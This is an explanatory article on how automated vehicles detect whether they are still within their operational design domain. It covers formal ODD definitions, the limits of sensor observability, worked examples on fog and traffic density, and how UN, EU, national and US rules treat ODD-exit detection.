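# How an automated vehicle can tell whether it is still within its operational design domain

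## Operational design domains and the problem of sensing them

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole task of driving, with nobody supervising. In practice, such systems work only on certain roads, below certain speeds and in certain weather. These conditions make up the system's operational design domain (ODD). When any of them no longer holds, the system has to stop driving or hand the vehicle to a person. A part of the system called the domain monitor therefore estimates, during driving, whether all current conditions lie within the ODD.

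To tell whether it is still within its operational design domain (ODD), a vehicle compares the permitted conditions with the conditions around it. It measures the latter with cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) and the trained software that interprets their data. Much of what an ODD typically excludes, such as dense fog or heavy snow, also makes those sensors and that software work worse.

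### Writing an ODD down

The usual definition comes from SAE International's *J3016* (2021), which also defines the industry's levels of driving automation. It defines an ODD as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or one feature of it, is "specifically designed to function". These include limits on environment, geography and time of day, and the required presence or absence of particular traffic or road features. One of its examples is a vehicle that operates only inside a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. Another is a feature for access-controlled freeways that needs low-speed traffic, fair weather, good lane markings and no construction work. The *OpenODD Concept Paper* from ASAM, which is standardising a language for ODDs, adds the example of a motorway system that may drive only on a four-lane divided motorway in dry conditions.

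To make such a description testable, developers break it into attributes, each a named condition with a range of possible values. ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (2023), sets requirements for a hierarchical taxonomy of operating conditions from which developers can define an ODD. The British standards body, BSI, has its own specification, PAS 1883, and its glossary entry *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) refers readers to it. Developers take attributes from such a taxonomy and set a limit on each.

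Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, works through a deliberately small case. The system may drive on motorways, where there are no pedestrians, up to 60 km/h. As a formula:

(road type = motorway) ∧ (pedestrian present = false) ∧ (speed < 60 km/h)

Even here, the formula does not match the sentence exactly. "Up to 60" includes 60 km/h, but the formula puts a vehicle travelling at exactly that speed outside the ODD. This mismatch will not cause a crash, but phrases like "fair weather" are much more open to interpretation than "up to 60".

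The ∧ signs (logical "and") mean that a single failed attribute puts the vehicle outside its ODD. A feature has one ODD, however many variables define it, and SAE International states that the feature will operate as designed only when all of them meet their criteria. A monitor that measures nine attributes well and the tenth badly can therefore fail to detect that the vehicle has left its ODD.

Shakeri adopts what he calls the permissive assumption for attributes that the specification leaves out. If a specification does not mention road type, for example, the system may drive on every road type. The rule is simple, but it creates a problem for monitoring. If nobody thought to list a condition, the vehicle is allowed to operate in any form of it, and the monitor will never check for it.

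A vehicle that leaves its ODD has left the conditions that its designers planned for, but the new conditions are not necessarily more dangerous. SAE International notes that a manufacturer may set the limits of an ODD partly for business reasons. A system that drives only in freeway traffic jams leaves its ODD when the traffic clears, even though the road has, if anything, become easier for a human driver.

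### What happens at the edge

Whether a person or the system must detect that a vehicle is leaving its operational design domain (ODD) depends on the level of automation. A driver support feature, SAE's term for anything at Level 1 or 2, does part of the driving while a person does the rest and supervises. That person also judges whether the feature should be on, and so does much of the ODD monitoring by eye. From Level 3 upward, the system is an automated driving system (ADS) and the person may stop supervising. SAE International describes all Level 3 and Level 4 features as monitoring and enforcing their own ODD limits while engaged, and as preventing engagement outside them. Level 5 would have no ODD limits. SAE's levels are a classification and impose no requirements; legal duties to detect an exit come from regulators.

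The fallback is the response to leaving the operational design domain or to a serious system failure. At Level 3, the ADS prompts a person to take over and keeps driving for at least several seconds while they do so. A Level 4 system must be able to perform the fallback itself and bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. Depending on what has gone wrong and where, this may mean stopping in the lane, pulling onto the shoulder or driving back to a depot.

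SAE International acknowledges that the ADS may operate outside its ODD for a time during the fallback. The vehicle then performs a delicate manoeuvre in conditions its normal driving was not designed for. Late detection is therefore riskier than early detection. SAE describes the system's role as determining whether the limits are *about to be* exceeded, so it is not enough for a monitor to recognise a fog bank once the vehicle is in it.

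A brief change in conditions need not count as an exit from the ODD, because the ADS determines when a change calls for fallback. SAE gives the example of a Level 3 highway feature that requires clearly visible lane lines. When the lines fade for a short stretch, the feature keeps driving by using a digital map or following the vehicle ahead. It asks the driver to take over when the lines disappear again for longer. This is sensible, since a vehicle that stopped for every worn patch of paint would itself be a hazard. But it also lets the system partly determine where its own boundary lies, so a reviewer checking whether the vehicle left its ODD needs to know how many seconds of interruption the developer chose to tolerate.

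### The world, the design and the present moment

Shakeri's main contribution is to distinguish three sets of conditions that people ordinarily conflate when they discuss ODDs: those that can occur in the world, those the system is designed for, and those that hold now. The table lists all three for the motorway example, with invented current conditions in the last column.

| Attribute | Values the world can present | Values the ODD permits | Value now |
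|---|---|---|---|
| Road type | motorway, regional, rural | motorway | motorway |
| Pedestrian present | true, false | false | false |
| Speed | any real number | below 60 km/h | 52 km/h |

In his notation each attribute A₁, …, Aₙ has a set of possible values D₁, …, Dₙ. The operational domain is every combination of them:

OD = D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ

The ODD is the subset of those combinations for which the specification comes out true. The current operational domain, or COD, is a single combination, the values at the vehicle's present time and place. (Shakeri objects on these grounds to the phrase "ODD taxonomy". The ISO and BSI documents classify what the world can present, which is the same for everybody, whereas an ODD belongs to one system and changes whenever its designers swap a sensor.)

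ODD monitoring is then the process of checking whether the COD, as the vehicle's sensors measure it, satisfies the specification:

COD ∈ ODD ⇔ Spec(COD) = true

The check is trivial to compute, but measuring the conditions is difficult. Let x be the true combination of conditions and x̂ the combination that the sensors deliver. The monitor can only evaluate Spec(x̂), while the vehicle's safety depends on Spec(x). If x is outside the ODD and x̂ is inside, the monitor misses the exit. If x is inside and x̂ is outside, the monitor signals a false exit, and the vehicle stops or hands over control unnecessarily. Shakeri leaves measurement error to future work, along with rules for how long a statement may go unfulfilled, as in the case of the faded lane lines. His notation does cover conditions at other times and places, so a monitor could evaluate the same specification for the stretch of road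 that the vehicle will reach in ten seconds, if it can estimate the values there.

### Why a missed exit matters

Developers show that an automated vehicle is safe under certain conditions, and the ODD sets many of those conditions. The scenarios that a vehicle may meet depend on its ODD, which is why ASAM calls the ODD fundamental to any safety evaluation. The University of York's guidance on safety assurance adds that developers who cannot demonstrate enough safety within the defined conditions may need to restrict them further. This is a legitimate way to build a safety case, but each added restriction is another condition that the vehicle has to detect on the road.

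Weyns and Andersson (2023), in *From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain*, point out that testing gives guarantees only for the parts of the ODD that the tests covered. They add that for systems with learned components, it may be hard to say in advance exactly where the ODD ends. They argue that all software has an ODD by virtue of its design, whether or not anyone has written it down. A written ODD can therefore misdescribe the system, and even a monitor that checks the written version perfectly will reproduce the error.

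The safety argument covers ODD exits that the monitor detects, because it includes the fallback, but it doesn't cover exits that the monitor misses. After a missed exit, the vehicle may still drive well, but no test result shows whether it will. No warning light comes on in the cabin, because the monitor that should trigger it has failed.

Suppose, using invented figures, that testing supports a rate of one serious failure per ten million hours inside the ODD. Suppose also that the vehicle spends one hour in ten thousand outside the ODD undetected, and fails once per hundred of those hours. The undetected hours then contribute 1/10,000 × 1/100, or one failure per million hours of driving, which is ten times the rate measured in testing. More testing inside the ODD would not lower this figure; that would require a better monitor or a system that copes better outside the ODD.

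### When a condition is observable

Whether a better monitor is possible depends on what can be inferred from the sensor data. Runtime verification, the theory of how to check a system by watching it run, offers a clear way to frame this question. In *Runtime Verification*, Bollig (2026) considers toy systems that emit a visible signal *p* at every step and may at some point suffer an error that the observer cannot see directly. In one system, a different signal, *r*, always appears two steps after the error, so the observer can infer that the error occurred. Another system emits *p* forever whether or not the error occurs, so no observer can distinguish its faulty runs from its fault-free ones.

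For driving, we can call a condition unobservable if a permitted value and a forbidden value of it can produce the same sensor data, and observable if the two produce distinguishable data in time to act. The time limit matters. In another of Bollig's systems, *r* always follows the error eventually, but the delay can be arbitrarily long, so the observer is certain to learn of the error but can't know when. That guarantee doesn't help a vehicle that needs several seconds to hand over control, because the detection could come after a crash.

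An ODD might permit only light traffic, and the vehicle might measure traffic by counting the cars in its camera images. The count would be zero on an empty road, but also on a busy road where fog hides every car. A monitor that uses only the count would classify the vehicle as inside its ODD in both cases.

Using the whole image helps somewhat, because a foggy road looks different from a clear one. But beyond the range at which the camera can pick out a car, an empty foggy road looks the same as a full one, so the monitor can detect the fog but not how much traffic is in it. Bollig's monitors have a third verdict, a question mark, besides true and false. It is the right output here, because detecting no cars does not mean that there are none.

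Adding a minimum visibility requirement to the ODD partly solves this problem. When fog reduces visibility below that limit, the vehicle is outside its ODD regardless of traffic, and the monitor can determine this without counting cars. The danger remains in fog that is thin enough to be permitted but thick enough to hide vehicles the monitor is supposed to count.

Whether a condition is observable also depends on both the condition and the vehicle's sensors. Shakeri mentions a vehicle with no detector for smoke in the air. Adding one may make the smoke observable. Before the vehicle is driven, developers can do much of this analysis by identifying, for each attribute, which permitted values their sensors would confuse with forbidden ones.

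Real sensors are noisy, so the answer is rarely a plain yes or no. Let z stand for the sensor data, p(z) for how often each reading occurs when the condition is permitted and q(z) for how often it occurs when it is forbidden. The overlap between the two,

overlap = ∫ min(p(z), q(z)) dz,

runs from 0, when the data always separate the cases, to 1, when they never do. If the two cases are equally likely, the best possible monitor working from z alone still errs at a rate of half the overlap, counting missed and false exits together. Better software can approach that floor and cannot get below it without other data.

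Bad weather tends to widen the overlap, and the vehicle has to detect bad conditions with sensors that those conditions degrade. This circularity is a much smaller problem for some attributes than for others. The vehicle can easily check a daylight restriction with a clock in any weather, and it can establish the road type from a map and its satellite position when the camera shows only grey. Degradation is useful for measuring visibility itself, since the loss of contrast in the image is a measurement of the fog that caused it. The problem is worst when a degraded sensor produces the same output as a healthy sensor in good conditions, as the car counter did in the fog. The US road-safety regulator has investigated whether Tesla's driver-support software properly detects that its cameras can no longer see well.

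## What regulators require a vehicle to detect about its own limits

In the text published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, UN Regulation No. 171 on driver assistance lets only the user of an automated driving system (ADS) look away from the road, because only an ADS can manage every situation reasonably expected inside its operational design domain (ODD). That reason no longer applies outside the ODD, and rules on automated driving increasingly require the vehicle itself to detect when it is leaving. They are much less specific about how early it must do so, and they mostly let the manufacturer decide how reliable that detection must be.

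A general duty to recognise the limits of the ODD fits type approval more easily than self-certification. Under type approval, which Europe and Japan use, an authority examines a type of vehicle before anyone may sell it, and can judge whether the manufacturer's argument is good enough. Under self-certification, the American system, the manufacturer declares that its vehicles meet federal standards and the regulator can investigate later, so the manufacturer needs a test with a clear result.

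### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body that writes international vehicle rules, adopted two regulations on automated driving. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise one another's type approvals. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States and China, and each country has to adopt it into its own law. Both have the same technical requirements, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an overview by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT. The session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists twelve parties in favour of the GTR, including the United States, China, the EU and Japan, and three abstentions.

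Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. In *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, Connected Automated Driving expected it to take effect about a month after the vote, but the United Nations (2026) treaty notice, dated 30 July 2026, gives a later date and still labels the text a draft. The regulation will count as adopted and enter into force six months after the notice, around 30 January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the parties to the 1958 agreement object.

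Under these rules, each ODD belongs to a feature, such as motorway driving or automated parking, and one car may have several features. The domain monitor therefore has to check the conditions for whichever feature is driving. The manufacturer must also describe how the ODD's attributes depend on one another. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) reports that WMG, a research department at the University of Warwick, proposed extending the guidance on this point to the attributes' values. For example, if a feature may drive at up to 100 km/h on a dry road but only 70 km/h in rain, a monitor that misses the rain will apply the wrong speed limit, even if it measures speed perfectly.

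A vehicle's response to leaving its ODD depends on whether the feature has a fallback user, who takes over on request. ADSF-1 features have one and ADSF-2 features do not. The January 2026 draft of the GTR required an ADSF-1 system to check continuously that this user is awake and correctly seated. If nobody takes over, the vehicle brings itself to a "mitigated risk condition", the UN's counterpart to the minimal risk condition. A British working paper of September 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, lists ODD exits among the reasons for entering that condition, alongside faults and collisions. Because a vehicle can respond only to an exit it has detected, a rule that requires a response also requires detection.

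The rules give no single performance figure for any of this. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's analysis of the January draft, contrasts their approach with a "bright-line performance metric". According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative told the World Forum in March 2026 that the drafts relied more on the manufacturer's safety management system, its safety case and the monitoring of vehicles in service than on strict tests with pass/fail criteria. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. An authority that wants to know how often a vehicle fails to detect the end of its ODD would therefore look in the safety management system, the safety case and the monitoring data.

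### What the safety case has to show

*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) works through such an argument for automated trucks that drive between freight hubs. The top claim is that a truck causes no unreasonable risk when it leaves its ODD. To support this, the manufacturer must show that the truck classifies the values of the ODD attributes correctly and recognises from them when it has left. A further claim is that the truck, once it has recognised an exit, carries out the manoeuvre that brings it to a minimal risk condition.

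The paper proposes the false negative rate for snowfall as one indicator to track once the trucks are in service. For a truck that may not drive in heavy snow, this would be

missed heavy snowfalls ÷ all heavy snowfalls the truck encountered.

The manufacturer can't use the truck's own logs to count how often it left its operational design domain without detecting the exit. If the truck fails to detect heavy snow, it logs light snow or none, and the record of the journey looks normal. Someone has to compare the log with a second source, such as a weather station or a person reviewing the video. In-service monitoring can therefore reveal missed exits only if the manufacturer also plans how to learn the true conditions.

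A guidance document for the two UN texts is still in draft. It explains the regulatory text with examples, covering how to define an ODD, structure a safety case and show that a simulation is credible, and which in-service events to report. The draft introduces no new obligations, according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), so it can help authorities interpret evidence consistently but can't impose a maximum miss rate on manufacturers. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) reports that the World Forum may adopt the guidance in March 2027. Regulation No. 185 is due to take effect some weeks before that.

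A proposed edit in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would replace "violation" of the ODD with "failure to meet the ODD conditions". The new phrase is better because a vehicle caught in a sudden hailstorm has left its ODD without anyone breaking a rule. The useful questions are when the vehicle detected this and what it did next.

Delegations have already found gaps in the text. Another British paper, dated 30 September, points out that Regulation No. 185 contains requirements with no matching provision for assessing them. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council say that the rules do not clearly define when a system-initiated deactivation begins, as GlobalAutoRegs also reports. This ambiguity matters for a domain monitor because an authority that wants to require ten seconds of warning before an exit has to know which event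 the ten seconds are counted from.

### Lane keeping and the 46-metre rule

UN Regulation No. 157 took effect in January 2021. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorway-type roads, initially at up to 60 km/h and, after a later amendment, at up to 130 km/h. The driver may look away but must take over when the system signals.

The manufacturer declares a forward detection range, the distance ahead at which the car can detect other road users. For a system limited to 60 km/h, this range must be at least 46 metres, and a test body checks the declared figure. Braking at 4 m/s², a car needs about 35 metres to stop from 60 km/h. That leaves 11 metres, or about 0.7 seconds at that speed, for the car to detect the obstacle and begin to brake.

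The regulation also requires the system to detect environmental conditions that shorten this range and to compensate for them. The system may block activation, return control to the driver or slow the car. If fog cut the range to 30 metres, a car with the same braking and reaction time could still stop within it at about 47 km/h. The regulation doesn't specify how large a loss of range the system must detect or how quickly. The manufacturer describes its strategy, and the approval authority assesses it.

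Noticing a loss of detection range is harder than demonstrating the range on a test track, where engineers can put a target at a known distance and check whether the car detects it. The road has no such target, so the car faces the same ambiguity as the car counter in the fog.

Regulation No. 157 distinguishes between planned and unplanned events that bring the system to its limits. A planned event is one the system knows about in advance, such as reaching the motorway exit where its permitted road ends. The system must ask the driver to take over early enough that the car could still stop before that point if the driver never responds. For unplanned events, such as bad weather, roadworks or missing lane markings, the system makes the request once it detects them.

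The system normally gives the driver at least ten seconds to take over before it begins its own stopping manoeuvre. At 60 km/h the car covers 167 metres in that time and about 35 more while braking. The total, roughly 200 metres, is more than four times the minimum detection range. A map can give 200 metres of warning before a motorway exit, but the car's sensors may not detect a fog bank from that far away, so the driver may have to take over inside it.

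### European and national rules

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs type approval of the automated driving system (ADS) in fully automated vehicles. Its technical annex requires the system to recognise the conditions and boundaries of its operational design domain (ODD), respond when a condition no longer holds, and anticipate when the vehicle will leave the ODD. The manufacturer sets the measurable limits. *Automated vehicles* (2026) follows EU rules and lists recognising ODD limits among the abilities that define an ADS. The regulation is still in force, with a consolidated version dated 24 March 2026, and an amendment adds separate specifications for automated valet parking.

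Since 2017, Germany's Road Traffic Act has required a system with a driver on standby to recognise when the driver must take control and to signal this with sufficient time in reserve, but it doesn't specify how many seconds. In 2021, Germany added rules for vehicles without a driver, which require the vehicle to recognise its system limits and bring itself to a minimal risk condition when it reaches them.

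Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle must be able to drive itself safely and legally in the locations and circumstances for which the government authorises it. The safety principles under the Act must aim for at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver. An authorisation limited to certain circumstances makes little sense unless the vehicle can recognise them, but the Act does not specify how accurately it must do so. That detail belongs in regulations and individual authorisations, and the government plans to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

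California's rules place more weight on when autonomous mode can be switched on. The rules that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted in 2018 required a manufacturer seeking to deploy driverless cars to certify that the cars could not operate in autonomous mode outside their disclosed ODD. Read literally, this requirement is impossible to meet, at least for weather limits, because sensors are noisy. The manufacturer also had to name common conditions, such as snow, fog or black ice, in which the car could not drive reliably, and explain how the car would react to them. The department proposed a broad revision in 2025.

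China published a mandatory national standard, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026. It covers cars, buses and trucks with Level 3 or Level 4 systems and will apply to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. If the fallback user of a Level 3 system fails to take over, the vehicle must manoeuvre to reach a minimum risk condition, and it must be able to change lanes to do so. China's delegate told a UN working party in January that the national rules built on the draft GTR and added more detailed provisions.

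### The United States

No federal motor vehicle safety standard requires an ADS to detect the end of its ODD. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which writes these standards, has mostly been examining how existing ones apply to vehicles of unusual design. Its *Technical Translation Research* (2025) reviewed 81 standards for this purpose. *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), a survey by the law firm Covington, reports 14 final rules published on 3 June 2026 to remove obsolete text. Neither the review nor the rules require an ADS to monitor its ODD.

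The American vote for the GTR does not create a requirement either. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each signatory is expected to begin incorporating all or part of an established GTR into national rules or tell the UN why it cannot. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving and will take comments until 31 July 2027. None of the fifteen proposed chapter titles mentions the ODD, although the chapters on system capabilities and safety cases could cover it.

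NHTSA's authority over safety defects partly fills this gap. A manufacturer must recall vehicles with a defect that creates an unreasonable risk to safety, even if the vehicles meet every federal standard. NHTSA can therefore investigate whether Tesla's software detects when its cameras are degraded, and Waymo could recall its vehicles over their behaviour on flooded roads, without a rule that specifically covers fog or floodwater. But a defect case usually starts after crashes, complaints or reports from the manufacturer, and there are none of these when a vehicle fails to detect that it has left its operational design domain but no harm results.

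### The duties compared

The rules impose four different duties, and a vehicle could perform well on one and badly on another. The table gives examples of each.

| Duty | Where it appears | What the rule fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent activation outside the ODD | UN Regulation No. 157; California's 2018 rules | Conditions must permit operation before the system switches on | How often the system may wrongly switch on |
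| Detect that an exit has happened | EU 2022/1426; German law on driverless vehicles | The vehicle must respond to the exit | Miss rate and detection delay |
| Foresee an exit | UN Regulation No. 157; EU 2022/1426; German law on standby drivers | Under No. 157, enough warning to stop before a planned event | How many exits caused by weather the vehicle must foresee |
| Detect reduced sensing range | UN Regulation No. 157 | At least 46 metres of declared range for systems limited to 60 km/h | How much lost range it must notice, and how quickly |

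None of the rules in the table limits how often a system may fail to detect that it has left its domain. The ten seconds in Regulation No. 157 apply to the handover and start only after the system has detected the problem, so they don't limit how long detection can take. The rules also don't require the domain monitor to use different sensors or software from those that drive the car. If sharing them threatened the claim that the vehicle is safe, the manufacturer would have to address this in its safety case under Regulation No. 185.

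### Should the manufacturer choose the level?

One argument for letting manufacturers set performance levels is that ODDs differ so much. A campus shuttle at 20 km/h can stop within a few metres, while a truck on a motorway needs far more distance. A required detection rate for snow would be pointless for a vehicle allowed to drive in snow, and might be too low for one that can't steer in it. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA, 2026) supports performance-based requirements over prescriptive ones.

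The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and their suppliers in the United States, also wants manufacturers to choose how they meet safety objectives. It argues that they already have a reason to define an ODD precisely, since a loose definition gives them more to validate. This is true, but it doesn't give them the same reason to build good detection. A manufacturer can reduce validation work by excluding heavy rain from the ODD and still build a poor rain detector, in which case the vehicle may drive in heavy rain without having been validated for it.

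The Alliance's own comments on the January draft also make many of the arguments against relying on safety cases alone. The Alliance objects that the GTR gives no measurable baseline for a "competent and careful human driver" and does not specify how many scenarios are enough. It doubts that any authority can yet assess safety cases in the depth the GTR expects, and it notes that the draft leaves unclear whether an independent reviewer may work for the manufacturer. Two authorities could read similar evidence about fog detection and reach opposite decisions. The Alliance proposes objective, scenario-based metrics, but it cites NHTSA's admission that the data and methods for such standards do not yet exist.

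A numerical requirement can also be misleading. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) derives requirements for a module that must distinguish a motorway, where a feature may drive, from a similar road beside it, where it may not. The module must correctly classify its position as inside or outside the ODD at least 99% of the time, with at most one false classification in ten hours. If it classified its position once a second, it would do so 36,000 times in ten hours, and the 99% limit would allow 360 errors. The two limits are equivalent only if it classifies its position once every six minutes, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 10 kilometres.

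Accuracy is also a poor measure of the errors that matter most. If a vehicle spends one hour in a thousand outside its ODD, a monitor that always reports "inside" is right 99.9% of the time but misses every exit. A useful common test would count missed and false exits separately, record how often the monitor makes a decision, and measure how long it takes to detect an exit. Regulators could require manufacturers to report these figures in a standard form before anyone agrees on a pass mark. Manufacturers could still choose their own designs, and authorities would at least be comparing the same quantities.

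## Sorting operating conditions by how well a vehicle can observe them

Before a manufacturer sets its own target for detecting ODD exits, it has to find out how well its vehicle can detect each attribute of the ODD, which varies greatly. For example, a car can tell almost without error that it is on a motorway, but not that the bend ahead is free of ice. Developers can find these differences by going through the ODD one attribute at a time.

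### Four questions for each attribute

For each attribute, the developer asks what measures it, whether the condition itself makes that measurement worse, how far ahead the vehicle can know the value, and how quickly the value changes.

*Implementation aspects of Distributed ODD attribute Value Awareness* (Vreeswijk, Khastgir and colleagues, 2023) gives a sample ODD for a system that drives at up to 15 km/h. The ODD excludes roundabouts, rain of any intensity, heavy snow, mist and fog, and road works in the vehicle's lane.

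Roundabouts are easy to observe because they are on the map, which weather doesn't affect, and the vehicle can check its whole route before it sets off. Fog is harder, because the vehicle measures it with sensors that fog impairs, detects it only at short range, and may find that it has thickened a minute later. Road works fall between the two. The vehicle knows about them in advance if it has an up-to-date list of works; otherwise, it has to recognise the cones.

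The sample ODD permits light snow but forbids even light rain, so near freezing the monitor has to distinguish the two, which often fall mixed together. Better sensors can't fully solve this, because the developer has set the limit between two conditions that have no clear physical boundary.

The exercise also shows that the sample ODD doesn't mention ice or grip. Because it uses the permissive rule that Shakeri formalised, it allows the vehicle to drive on sheet ice. This may be tolerable at 15 km/h, since the vehicle could still stop in about 11 metres, but the same omission would be much more dangerous at 100 km/h.

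### Five classes of attribute

The answers suggest five classes. They are a working arrangement and do not come from a standard.

| Class | Examples | Does the condition degrade the measurement? | How far ahead the vehicle can know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known from map or clock | Road type, roundabouts, time of day | No, though the map may be out of date | The whole route |
| Measured by a dedicated instrument | Air temperature, ambient light | Rarely | Only at the vehicle |
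| Inferred through task perception | Visibility, lane markings, traffic density | Often, and sometimes severely | Up to sensor range, which shrinks in bad weather |
| Revealed only by contact | Available grip, water depth | Rarely, but the vehicle is already exposed | Not at all |
| Not knowable from the vehicle in time | Fog over the next hill, ice around a bend | There is nothing to measure yet | Not at all without off-board information |

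An attribute's class depends on the vehicle and on how much warning the vehicle needs. A windscreen sensor measures rain at the car, but no instrument on the car measures rain two kilometres ahead. A thermometer on the bumper measures the air temperature there, but the road surface on the next bridge may be several degrees colder.

An attribute's class can also change with the weather. For example, a camera detects lane markings well until snow covers them. The developer should therefore record the worst class an attribute falls into under any conditions the ODD permits, since a monitor designed for the best case will fail under the worst of those conditions.

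### How the TM4CAD project rated attributes

The most detailed published ratings come from TM4CAD, a project for European road authorities that ended in March 2023. It aimed to help them decide what information to supply to automated vehicles, so it rated attributes more by how they change and how much people need to know about them than by how well a car can sense them.

Vreeswijk and colleagues sort attributes by whether they cause ODD exits at fixed or changing locations. Lane widths and curves are fixed, while fog, wind and traffic density are not. Some of the ratings are debatable. They Classify wet surfaces, ice and road friction as fixed, but not snow, slush and puddles. Ice returns to the same bridges and shaded bends, but a bridge that is icy at dawn may be dry by noon, so a developer who takes "fixed" to mean "known from the map" would misclassify ice. The project also warns that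 the vehicle's map may not include every fixed location.

They consider separately whether an exit is planned or unplanned, a distinction that Regulation No. 157 also makes. A fog bank causes an unplanned exit if the car's sensors discover it, but a planned one if a report arrives early enough. They recommend adding a time element to any attribute that could cause an unplanned exit. The vehicle must then receive updates at intervals shorter than the time the attribute takes to change significantly. For visibility, they put that time at around a minute, in which a car at 100 km/h travels about 1.7 kilometres.

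CEDR (2022), the association of European road directors that funded the project, adds in its slides that the required refresh rate affects how much infrastructure and connectivity authorities have to pay for. The slides also state that off-board sensors can measure any ODD attribute but don't need to measure every one. For example, a car can measure the surrounding air temperature itself, so it gains little from a roadside message about it.

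The priority ratings come from *Information exchange between traffic management centres and automated vehicles* (Kulmala, Kotilainen and colleagues, 2023). For road maintenance operators, traffic managers and developers of automated vehicles, the project rated how much each group needs an attribute, how serious it would be for safety if the information were missing, and how much extra work it would take to provide. It considered traffic jams, bad weather and road works, and gave 40 attributes high priority overall. The project left out time criticality (how urgently the information must arrive) because it expected this to have little effect on the overall priorities, and covered it under information quality instead.

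The project checked these priorities in workshops and in a survey of vehicle manufacturers. The survey went through a research consortium, so Kulmala and colleagues caution that the answers do not represent the views of the manufacturers' strategic decision-makers.

The ratings are useful for deciding what to work on first, but a highly rated attribute may be easy or hard for a car to observe. For automated vehicles, the locations of road boundaries and the friction of the road surface both receive the top score for need and for safety. A map supplies the boundary locations, but the friction may become apparent only when a tyre slips. A developer could use the project's ratings to find the attributes that matter most, then use the five classes to see which of those will be hard for the vehicle to observe.

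Lane-by-lane traffic speed and density also receive high priority overall. The project rates the extra work that infrastructure support for them would create for traffic managers at its highest level. For now, a vehicle with a traffic limit in its ODD will often have to measure the traffic itself.

### Counting traffic that the vehicle can't see

Traffic density is the number of vehicles per kilometre of lane. The monitor can estimate it from the vehicles that task perception has already detected and located:

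density = N / (L × m),

where N is the number of vehicles counted, L is the length of road in kilometres and m is the number of lanes.

Suppose an ODD permits up to 20 vehicles per kilometre of lane, and the monitor counts them over 200 metres of a three-lane motorway. That is 0.6 kilometres of lane, so the limit is 12 vehicles. If the true density is 30 vehicles per kilometre of lane, the stretch holds 18 vehicles and the monitor should report an exit from the ODD. But if fog hides everything beyond 100 metres and the traffic is evenly spread, the monitor counts only 9 vehicles. It divides by 0.6, gets a density of 15, and wrongly classifies the density as permitted.

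The obvious correction is to divide by the length of lane that the car can see. Nine vehicles in 0.3 kilometres of lane gives the correct density, 30 per kilometre. But any error in the monitor's estimate of visibility then carries over to the density. If it estimates visibility at 160 metres when the true figure is 100, it calculates a density of about 19 and again fails to detect that the car has left its operational design domain.

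A shorter stretch of road also makes the count less reliable. If vehicles were scattered at random along the road, a monitor with a clear view of all 200 metres would count 12 or fewer about 9% of the time when the true density was 30. With a view of only 100 metres, it would count 6 or fewer, and so miss the exit from the operational design domain, about 21% of the time. Real drivers keep gaps between their cars, which should make the count steadier, but the monitor still loses information as the fog thickens.

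Large vehicles cause the same error in clear weather. A truck 2.5 metres wide, 20 metres ahead of the camera in the middle lane, hides an area that widens with distance. At 90 metres from the camera, this area is 2.5 × 90/20, or about 11 metres, wide, which is the full width of three ordinary motorway lanes. On a straight, level road, the truck therefore hides all the traffic beyond that point. Denser traffic usually puts more vehicles in the way, so the count tends to fall furthest short when the road is busiest. Kulmala and colleagues give the share of heavy vehicles low overall priority, but it is particularly relevant to a monitor that counts traffic by camera.

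A better monitor would record how much of the road its sensors can't see and calculate the lowest and highest densities that fit the evidence. In the fog example, it has counted 9 vehicles, and 300 metres of lane are hidden. Each car in a stationary queue takes up about 7.5 metres, so the hidden stretch could hold 40 more. The true density is therefore between 15 and 82 vehicles per kilometre of lane. The limit of 20 lies inside that range, so the monitor should report that whether the density is within the limit is unknown.

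With this method, the monitor can prove that traffic is too heavy even in poor visibility, because 13 confirmed vehicles exceed the limit. It needs to see most of the road to prove that traffic is light.

Traffic speed provides some further evidence. Slow traffic on a motorway usually means that it is crowded, and the vehicle can measure the speed of the nearest cars even in moderate fog. However, drivers also slow down because of fog, so a monitor that treats slow traffic as dense traffic will report false exits on nearly empty roads. This is usually a safer error than missing an exit, but it makes the vehicle less useful.

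### How much warning the vehicle needs

Whether the vehicle observes a condition in time depends on how far it travels before it can stop. During its reaction time t, a car at speed v covers a distance vt. It then brakes. On a level road, the tyres can supply a braking force of at most μmg, where μ is the available grip, m is the car's mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². Over a braking distance s, this force has to remove all the car's kinetic energy:

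½mv² = μmg × s

The mass cancels, so s = v²/(2μg). Adding the distance covered during the reaction time gives:

d = vt + v²/(2μg)

The table uses a reaction time of 0.5 seconds. Grip of 0.8 is typical of dry asphalt, 0.5 of a wet road and 0.1 of ice. The last column is for braking at 0.4 g. Vreeswijk and colleagues advise that a vehicle heading for a minimal risk condition should brake more gently than 0.4 g, because a car behind might run into it.

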